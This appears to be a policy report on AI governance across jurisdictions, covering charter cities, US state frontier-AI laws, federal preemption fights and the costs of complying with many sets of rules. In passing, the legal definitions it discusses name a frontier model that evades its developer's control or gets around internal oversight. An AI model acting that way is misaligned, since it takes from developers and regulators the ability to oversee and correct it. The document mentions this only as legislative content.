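Advocates of charter cities see governance as an industry with too little competition. They argue that a national government can perform badly for decades because its people can't easily leave, while a new city starts empty and has to attract residents. Each resident chooses to move there and signs an agreement setting out the terms. On this view, Próspera is more consensual than Honduras, because most Hondurans never chose their country.

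In *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), the historian Quinn Slobodian gives a much darker account. He describes market radicals who admired Hong Kong, Singapore, Dubai and other places where business was free and voters had limited power. He argues that they concluded they didn't need to win elections if they could create enough zones within nation states, each with its own rules for investors. Slobodian thinks the lack of democracy in these zones is often what attracts people to them. Fernando García Rodríguez, who was Castro's commissioner against the zones, similarly told la diaria that Próspera was a state within a state, and an experiment to find out whether people can do away with the state altogether.

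Much of the disagreement is about whose consent counts. Próspera's residents agreed to its charter, but people in the neighboring village of Crawfish Rock did not. PeaceLink describes protests there in 2020 over the lack of consultation. The company's filing quotes a local newspaper report that about 40% of the village's roughly 400 people worked in the zone by late 2023 and that residents rallied in its support. Both accounts may be accurate, since villagers can want the jobs and still object that nobody asked them before a private government arrived, particularly when the law allowed the state to expropriate land for it.

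Slobodian is right that the most admired zones were seldom democratic, but this doesn't mean that zones in general let investors escape democracy. Poland has had special zones since the 1990s, and they have mostly provided ordinary tax relief. Honduran voters elected a government that repealed the zone law, though their control was incomplete because the repeal may cost them $1.63 billion.

Slobodian stresses that zones depend on states to create and protect them, and the successful ones had strong backers, such as Beijing, London or Dubai's ruling family. If that is true, advocates can't also rely on zones to hold strong states in check.

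### Growth, reform and the dispersal of power

A finding that zones raise output by 20% does not show who can overrule them. Showing that zones disperse power would require cases where a zone made an important decision against its national government's wishes and the decision stood, but such cases are hard to find.

Hong Kong is the most important case. It had its own courts, currency and trade policy, and a treaty between Britain and China promised it a high degree of autonomy for 50 years from 1997. It was also far richer and larger than any charter city is likely to be. In 2020, after mass protests, Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without going through its legislature, and the authorities arrested many leading opposition politicians. Hong Kong remained a major financial centre. Economic autonomy can therefore survive the loss of political autonomy, so a zone's economic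 success is a poor guide to how well it could resist its host government.

An AI zone would be weaker than Hong Kong in some respects. It would import its chips and probably rely on its host's power grid. If the zone attracted one large developer, that company might supply most of its jobs and taxes, and could influence the zone more easily than it could influence a country. A zone also mainly changes the rules for work done inside it, so a developer that trains its models in Alatau still has to follow European rules to sell in Europe.

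The evidence on reform does apply to AI, but only for rules whose effects stay mostly local, such as how a clinic uses AI to read scans or where a driverless bus may run. The same limit applies to experiments by American states. The Korean design suits such tests better than the Honduran one. If an exemption ends after two years unless officials renew it, a mistake is easy to correct, whereas under a 50-year guarantee the host country has to pay to change rules it has learned don't work.

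## What has rule-making by American states produced?

An American state's power to make laws is more secure than a special economic zone's, because it comes from the Constitution and the national government can't simply take it back. A president who dislikes a state's AI law has to get Congress to displace it, defeat it in court or pressure the state's politicians. The Trump administration has tried all three since 2025, which makes the states the largest current test of governing AI through many jurisdictions.

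### What the states have passed

In the first half of 2026, 29 states enacted 109 AI laws, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). The count comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counts data-centre laws separately. By the same date in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121 laws, and by the end of that year 46 states had enacted 159.

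The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, reached a different count of 131 enacted laws and 1,134 bills in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On those figures, nearly nine in ten of the bills had not become law. Critics of state regulation tend to quote the number that includes bills. In Semafor's *Debatable*, for example, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a group affiliated with a pro-AI super PAC, warned of about 1,200 proposals and laws across the 50 states.

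The drop from 39 states to 29 may reflect federal pressure, but legislative calendars may also explain it. Ten of the states without a new law were still in session in July, and four states, including Texas, hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Babwah Brennen found no simple pattern in which states passed AI laws. States under full Republican control did so almost as often as those under full Democratic control (61% against 69%). The states that passed none had more federal broadband money on average, which would be consistent with states fearing they would lose it, but moving California alone to the other group reverses the order.

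Most of the activity concerns particular uses of AI. States were most active on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, with more than 100 bills and 14 new laws. These laws generally require a warning that the chatbot isn't human, and measures against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. At least six laws restrict how health insurers use AI. Others deal with fake intimate images, mental health, professional licensing and prices that software adjusts automatically. Both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states have passed such laws. Iowa and Washington restricted insurers, and Nebraska and Connecticut regulated pricing. A state can try out most of these rules without much risk to its neighbours.

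### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

By July 2026 three states had passed laws about catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and amended it the following spring. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

The laws are about disasters. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Assembly's version of the amendments, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

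- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

California's law contains the same definition, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out.

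| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds | The same two tiers, frontier and large frontier developers |
| Duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report publicly on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; respect whistleblower protections | Publish and follow a safety framework; report publicly on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same as California, plus an independent audit every year |
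| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Fines, with a separate amount for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The laws resemble each other because the legislatures copied from one another. New York's original act defined a large developer by its spending on computing power and allowed fines of $10 million, rising to $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes how the amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the fines to a tenth. Convergence therefore weakened New York's law in one respect. Illinois then borrowed from both states but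 went further by adding the audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* treats as the notable difference.

The main duties of these three laws don't conflict in the strict sense, because a company can obey each law without breaking the others. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline, and an audit for Illinois breaks no rule in New York. The company still has to send reports to three state agencies and check small differences in wording.

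Lawyers differ on how to describe the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to an "emerging patchwork". The first description seems more accurate for frontier developers. New York also planned for a national rule by letting the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is equivalent or stricter.

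### Age checks and limits on data

Conflicts are more likely in online safety. At a panel in Washington in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave the example of laws that require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect or keep (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

A company might check that a user is an adult by asking for a photo of an identity card. A data-protection rule may forbid the company to collect the photo, or require it to delete the photo soon afterwards. The company may then have little proof that it checked if a regulator later asks.

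A company can often satisfy both rules, for example by paying an outside firm to inspect the card and answer only yes or no. It can also apply each state's rule only to people in that state, but then it has to collect more data to find out where they are. Keith doesn't report Schruers naming two statutes that no company could obey together, and Schruers's members have an interest in making the problem sound large. But the states do disagree about age checks. Babwah Brennen notes that Republican-backed chatbot bills are more likely to demand strong age verification and parental oversight.

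### The federal response

The first attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove Senator Cruz's ten-year moratorium from the budget bill. That December, supporters tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

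President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme. The order exempted some subjects, including child safety and data-centre infrastructure, and Babwah Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators towards those subjects.

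The order did not cancel any state law, because a president can't create new federal law alone. Alan Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued this within days in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). The administration therefore had to rely on lawsuits, money and persuasion.

The White House used persuasion in Utah, a Republican state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, had proposed HB 286, a frontier AI bill with the same thresholds as California's law. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and those with popular chatbots that minors could reach to publish a child-protection plan as well. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed"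 to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

In March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House said in it that states should not regulate AI development because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The framework would have let states keep enforcing general child-protection laws.

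Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, in which software for decisions such as hiring or lending treats people worse because of race, age or a similar trait. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The suits may have hurried the change, but they were not the only cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

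On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that federal law overrides a state law even though Congress never expressly said so, usually because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law obstructs the federal one. Courts decide whether a state law is preempted, so the FTC would mainly be telling judges and companies its view. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal.

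### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt at a federal statute, the Great American AI Act, began in June 2026 as a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use the models. On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove this ban. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

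Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. But in other respects it would go further than any of them:

- Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside body. It would report at least every six months on whether their safety measures were adequate, including for models they use only internally.
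- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.
- State attorneys general could ask to receive companies' reports and could sue for some of the penalties.

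In return, the states would lose part of their power to legislate. Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would set a national ceiling by barring them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the ceiling's targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

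The ceiling does little to resolve the conflicts that companies complain about. The bill replaces state laws on frontier safety, although the three laws already match, and explicitly leaves age verification to the states, whose rules differ. Read literally, it also seems to stop states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving any AI model, even though the federal duty to report covers only frontier models.

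On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the bill does would stand, and the bill would override weaker ones. If the final federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a ceiling would remove New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would keep it. But New York's text counts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt. The FRONTIER Act counts the theft even if no one is hurt. The federal rule is stronger here, so it would replace New York's under a floor.

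Someone would therefore have to decide whether a state law is "more protective", and whether to compare whole laws or single clauses. A yearly audit that covers many companies might protect people more or less than an assessment every six months that covers only a few. Trahan hadn't released the full text by the end of November, so it is unclear how the bill would settle these questions.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

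Democrats can't pass a federal floor on their own, though. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June that even a Republican government would need a bipartisan deal to preempt the states. Democrats who want to protect the states now need one too. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

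### One rulebook or many

Companies have a better argument against state regulation than the number of state laws. One large state's rules for frontier models may end up applying everywhere through the California effect. People in Wyoming would then live under rules made by a California legislature they can't vote out. Frontier risks also cross state borders, and a state government has no intelligence agencies to help it judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

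Schruers adds that states may define AI products differently. He thinks this would hurt small businesses most and might lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. At the panel he said the objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". CCIA also estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion, but the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

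State lawmakers answer that Congress keeps proposing to replace their laws but hasn't passed a replacement. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the panel. The pace of recent legislation supports him. California and New York enacted companion-chatbot laws in 2025, and states enacted 14 more in the first half of 2026. The three-year limit comes from the June draft, but the bar in the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no expiry date, so his objection is stronger for the subjects that act covers. The 203 legislators also warned that technology companies would use a freeze to challenge other state laws in court. For example, a company sued by a state for misleading customers could argue that the state is really regulating how the company built its model.

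The two sides disagree less about frontier models than they appear to. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep subjects such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, told Semafor that she wanted a national standard that still let states go further. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, came to support the FRONTIER Act after its drafters narrowed the preemption, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

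A national law is the natural place for frontier safety rules, but that is a weak reason to remove the state laws before one exists. A national law that set only minimum requirements would also let any state add new duties later, which would be inconvenient for companies. Whether it would be worth the inconvenience depends on how far one trusts Congress to update its own rules as AI changes.

### Whether states constrained a frontier developer

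None of the three frontier laws forbids a company to train or release a model, or limits how much risk a model may pose. Each company writes its own safety framework and must follow it. New York's legislature acknowledged in the text of its law that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily.

The laws turn these voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer that ignores its framework, or misleads the public about following it, breaks the law. But it can lawfully weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fines are also small. New York's maximum of $3 million is about 80 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Only California's law was in force by December 2026, so there is little evidence of how these duties work in practice.

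The duties on internal use may matter more for the concentration of power, because rules on what a company sells usually don't cover a model it uses only internally. New York's text requires large developers to send a state office summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, normally every three months. The office keeps the summaries confidential but may share them with other government bodies. This gives officials outside Washington some knowledge of systems the public can't see, but it doesn't give them the power to shut those systems down.

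However, the laws were not written to address seizures of power. They define catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, so an official could use AI to escape the checks of elections and courts without triggering the laws. New York's definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The FRONTIER Act would constrain developers much more, because a federal official could order a company to stop using a model. That would help against a reckless company, but a corrupt administration could misuse the power against a favoured company's rivals. The bill has some safeguards. The Secretary has to justify a final order in writing and tell Congress, a federal court can set the order aside, and the president can't restrict a model on these grounds by another route. But Section 9(b) would remove the state laws, leaving fewer independent authorities to notice a threat that the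 Secretary chose to ignore.

### How easily Washington constrained a state

The administration's formal attempts to stop the states had achieved little by the end of November 2026. Congress had refused a moratorium, the FTC's statement was unfinished, and the new task force had not won a court ruling striking down a state AI law. New York and Illinois went ahead with their frontier AI laws after the executive order. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

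Informal pressure may have worked better, at least in Utah. A letter from the White House matters much more to Republican legislators, who may want the president's support later, than to Illinois's Democratic governor. This fits Grumbach's finding that national party coalitions shape what states do.

It is hard to prove that the letter made HB 286 fail, since bills often fail in a second chamber for other reasons. After opposing the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back in the 2027 session.

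## What does it cost to comply with many sets of rules, and who pays?

Companies that want one national AI law complain most about the expense of following many state laws. That expense could also affect the concentration of AI power. If complying with ten sets of rules cost a start-up a fifth of its revenue and a large company almost none of its own, having many jurisdictions could weaken the large company's competitors.

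A company that has to follow many sets of rules faces three different costs:

- finding out what each jurisdiction requires and whether it applies to the company;
- meeting duties that overlap, such as sending similar reports to several agencies;
- building separate versions of a product where duties conflict.

Even a company that is exempt from a law has to pay someone to read it before deciding that it doesn't apply. The company has to pay again whenever the legislature amends the law.

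When laws overlap, complying with all of them usually costs less than complying with each one separately. For example, a frontier developer can write one safety framework and use most of it in California, New York and Illinois, whose laws largely match.

Conflicting duties can cost much more, because a company has to write, test and maintain a second product. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) describes a hypothetical company whose California and Texas offices can't work together through one AI tool because the two states' rules conflict.

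### A formula for overlapping duties

Suppose that complying in one jurisdiction costs F, that a company sells in n jurisdictions, and that it can reuse a share s of the work in each additional one. Then:

cost = F × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

The company pays F in full once. In each of the other n − 1 jurisdictions, it pays only for the work it can't reuse.

Suppose F is $200,000, n is 10 and s is 0.6. Each additional jurisdiction then costs $80,000, and the total is $920,000. That is 18.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 million a year, but only about 0.02% for one that takes in $5 billion. In the table, only s changes.

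| Share of work the company can reuse | Total cost | Share of $5 million revenue | Share of $5 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | 40% | 0.04% |
| 60% | $920,000 | 18.4% | 0.02% |
| 90% | $380,000 | 7.6% | 0.01% |
| All | $200,000 | 4% | 0.004% |

The larger company probably has more products to check, so its F would be higher. But even if its F were 50 times as high, its total would be $46 million, or 0.9% of revenue, and the small company would still pay a share of its revenue about twenty times larger.

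Complying with nearly identical rules in ten jurisdictions can cost a company less than complying with very different rules in three. Governments can also let companies reuse more of their compliance work without changing what they require, for example by accepting a report that a company wrote for another regulator.

The formula leaves out the costs of learning the rules and building separate products. It also assumes, unrealistically, that every jurisdiction costs the same. If two jurisdictions' rules conflict, the second can cost more than F, because the company has to build another product as well as comply there.

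### Exemptions for small firms

If all ten jurisdictions exempt companies with less than $10 million in revenue, the $5 million company pays only to confirm that it is exempt, while the $5 billion company still pays $920,000.

An exemption helps less when only some jurisdictions grant it. If five of the ten jurisdictions exempt small companies, the small company's bill falls from $920,000 to $520,000, which is still 10.4% of its revenue. If nine exempt them, the bill is $200,000, because the company still has to do the full compliance work for the tenth.

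Small companies avoid most of the cost of US states' frontier AI laws, because the heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. These laws are unlikely to stop a start-up from competing with OpenAI. Laws on chatbots or hiring software are more likely to affect small companies, because they can afford to build those products.

The EU's AI Act exempts companies mostly based on what their AI does, not their size. *AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, cites the European Commission's conclusion that most small and medium-sized companies would escape the obligations because their AI isn't high-risk. Those that build high-risk systems still have to meet the core requirements. They get some help, including free supervised testing, simpler documentation templates and lower assessment fees, according to PYMNTS's *Not Just for Big Tech*.

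A good reason not to exempt companies by size is that a small company can harm many people. A company with ten employees can sell software that ranks a million job applicants, and an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects is harmed as much as if the developer were large. Exempting the developer saves it the cost of complying but may leave the people its software harms to bear the losses.

Exemptions can also discourage growth. In the example, a company whose revenue rises just past $10 million faces a bill of $920,000, or about 9% of revenue. It might stay small, or sell itself to a larger company that already complies, which would increase concentration. Duties that increase gradually as a company grows would reduce this problem. Some exempt companies will have to do much of the work anyway, because customers that have to document their AI, such as hospitals, will ask their suppliers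 for the documents.

### American estimates

CCIA's estimate of $600 billion through 2035 projects how much the federal budget would gain if Congress preempted state AI laws, with $561 billion coming from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper contracts. It doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance. CCIA also has an interest in the result, because it lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes.

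CCIA bases the tax figure on a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American economic output by 1.5% by 2035. It attributes this whole increase to preemption and assumes that the federal government collects 17.3% of it. The calculation is valid only if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. Yet the same analysis reports that American workers who use AI are already 15% more productive, although states have been passing AI laws for years.

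The contract figure depends on a more modest assumption, that preemption would raise AI adoption among federal contractors by 20%. If preemption accounted for a fifth of the projected economic gain instead of all of it, the extra tax would be about $112 billion. That figure is no more reliable, because nobody has measured preemption's share of the gain.

Only six months earlier, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, had estimated a much smaller benefit of up to $269 billion in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). Between the two estimates, the contract savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion and the extra tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion, mainly because Wagener used different projections of what AI would do.

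In a projection for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) estimate that applying Colorado's 2024 AI Act nationwide could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. They take a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank, that the act would lower productivity in Colorado by 1%, and extend it to the whole country.

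This projection estimates what one strict law would cost if it applied across the country, so it doesn't isolate the cost of complying with a patchwork of different laws. Colorado also replaced the act before its main duties took effect, so nobody can check the projection against actual costs.

Crenshaw and Richards also warn that a local coffee shop will hesitate to use AI to expand into other states. They cite compliance costs of nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses under California's privacy and cybersecurity rules. But California's privacy law covers few coffee shops. It generally applies only to businesses that have more than about $26.6 million in revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or earn most of their money from selling data.

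A third of small-business owners surveyed said they would use AI less if they had to follow rules like Colorado's and California's. But people often predict their own reactions badly, and few of the owners can have known exactly what the rules required.

Some supporters of state laws dismiss the cost. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an opinion piece, calls it trivial for trillion-dollar companies and says critics don't even estimate it. The cost of frontier safety reports probably is trivial for those companies. But a cost that is trivial for Google may be large for a company that hopes to compete with it, so the argument should not reassure people who worry about market concentration.

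### The 17% and €400,000 figures

Since 2021, people have claimed that complying with the EU's AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI and that it costs a small business €400,000. Both figures come from research for the European Commission. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much time staff would spend on each task in the draft law and put a price on that time. For a typical AI system costing €170,000, it estimated the cost of compliance at about €29,000, or 17%.

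In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Benjamin Mueller (2021) claimed that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry American think tank.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had apparently multiplied 17% by all investment in AI. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were 10% of the total, so this correction alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% also applies only to a company that does none of the required work already, and most companies check that their software is accurate whether or not a law requires it.

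The €400,000 figure is a worst case for a company's first year. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking and documenting a product, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS thinks Mueller added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance. A Commission official instead told Tech Monitor that the number came from one expert on medical-device companies with 100 employees. In both accounts, the figure applies to a company that starts with no quality system.

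Voss (2022), a paper from the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, used the figure to argue that the law would cut a typical small company's profits by 40%. Its example company has €10 million in sales and a 10% profit margin, so €400,000 would take 40% of one year's profit. But maintenance at €71,400 would take only about 7% of profit in each later year.

Mueller told Tech Monitor, in reply to one of the corrections, that the law favours established companies if they already have quality systems and new companies don't. This is a good point, because the average cost can be low even if new companies face a serious barrier. He also called the Commission's 10% assumption arbitrary, and pointed out that up to 35% of the European economy is in sectors named in the high-risk list. The Commission answered that the law covers particular uses in those sectors, not everything in them.

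Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, still cite the original figures of 17% and €400,000 as upper estimates, despite the corrections. They correctly argue that complying with rules in several jurisdictions would raise the percentage. But if 17% were correct for the EU and a company could reuse 60% of the work, a second jurisdiction with equally expensive rules would raise the total to about 24%, not 34%.

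Other estimates vary widely depending on the method. Intellera (2022) calculated the cost for one hypothetical AI company with about €23 million in revenue, with results ranging from €229,444 (1% of revenue) to €3,977,779 (17.3%). The highest figure comes from treating costs as a fixed proportion of the value of the AI market, as the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform explains, and implies that the company would need about 70 full-time compliance staff. The lowest is based on the company getting help from publicly supported innovation centres, and implies that it would need two.

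A European Commission cost table puts the cost of meeting the requirements at only €6,000 to €7,000 per application, and the cost of verifying compliance at €3,000 to €7,500. It also allows €1,000 to €2,000 a day for auditing a quality system. That daily rate may be too low, since BSI (2025), a British certification company, lists a rate of €545 an hour for changing certificates under the Act, or about €4,360 for an eight-hour day. The comparison is rough because audits are different work, but BSI's rate is a price a company actually charges.

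For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated much smaller percentages. It put compliance at about €820,000 for a model that costs €61 million to develop (1.34% of the development cost) and about €1.4 million for one that costs €2 billion (0.07%). The Future Society, a non-profit that favoured stricter rules, used the toughest version of the draft law. These figures, too, are projections, based on salaries, interviews and prices in other industries. But they show the effect of fixed costs, because the larger model costs 33 times as much to develop but less than twice as much to bring into compliance.

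Nobody has measured what the Act's high-risk duties cost, because the EU has postponed them. The original study counted only compliance costs. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that it therefore omits the extra burden on small companies and any costs that companies pass on to customers. A company with few competitors could probably pass on much of its costs.

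### Fifteen Canadian organisations

The most direct figures on following several sets of AI rules at once come from Canada, where federal and provincial requirements overlap. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, used data from five federal bodies, five provincial bodies and five companies that operate in several provinces.

Organisations that assessed an AI system separately for each jurisdiction spent 192 to 256 staff hours on it over 12 to 16 weeks. Those that lacked the skills themselves also paid $45,000 to $75,000 for outside experts. Keeping up with changes took 40 to 60 hours a year. They still missed about 15% of the requirements. Taxpayers would bear much of this cost, since ten of the 15 organisations are public bodies.

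The separate sets of documents shared 60% to 70% of their content, which gives a rough value for s. An organisation that needs three to four weeks for one jurisdiction would need 12 to 16 weeks for four if it reused nothing. With s at 0.65, the formula gives about six to eight weeks. The organisations could have saved roughly half the time, but the documents used different structures and terminology for similar content. So s depends on how regulators design their forms and how companies organise the work, as well as on what the laws require.

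Etemad also compared the rules and found 23 overlapping requirements but only two potential conflicts. Organisations could resolve both conflicts by doing more, for example by following the stricter rule.

A more difficult conflict is between testing for bias and protecting privacy. To find out whether software treats ethnic groups differently, an organisation needs data on people's ethnicity, which privacy law may forbid it to collect. This conflict can arise within a single jurisdiction, so giving one government all the authority over AI would not solve it.

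These figures are closer to measurement than the American and European projections, but they are weak evidence. Fifteen organisations are too few to represent Canada, and the 12 to 16 weeks seem to be the time for one jurisdiction multiplied by an average of four. Etemad's company also promotes the framework that the paper recommends for reducing the burden. The finding about conflicts may not apply to the United States, because Canada's provinces have passed few AI laws so far and its privacy commissioners have deliberately coordinated.

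### Data protection law and concentration

The best evidence that complying with regulation can increase concentration comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, and also applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained much of the share. Websites probably favored large vendors because they could be liable for what vendors did with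 visitors' data and trusted large companies to comply.

Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, when the number of vendors and overall concentration were back to roughly their earlier levels. It persisted among advertising vendors, whom regulators watched most closely. People who cite the 17% figure as proof that regulation creates monopolies usually leave out this reversal.

In a 2022 working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries by how exposed they were to the GDPR through sales to European consumers. Profits at the more exposed companies fell by about 8% and sales by 2%. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. This supports the idea that compliance costs fall more heavily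 on small companies, although other changes after 2018 could also have affected companies that sell to Europe.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. Two years after the law took effect, the EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than the comparison predicted. Mert Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. A cost like this grows with the amount of data a company uses, so it doesn't automatically favour large companies the way a fixed cost does.

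All three studies concern one law, the GDPR, which applied across the EU. They can show what happens when companies face demanding new rules, but not what it costs when rules differ between jurisdictions. The GDPR replaced national data protection laws, making the rules both more uniform and stricter, and concentration among web vendors still rose, at least briefly. A single national AI law with high fixed costs could therefore also favour large companies.

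### The cost of the differences

To measure the cost of differing rules, researchers would have to compare companies whose rules vary by jurisdiction with similar companies whose rules are equally strict but uniform. Such comparisons are rare, and most published figures are projections.

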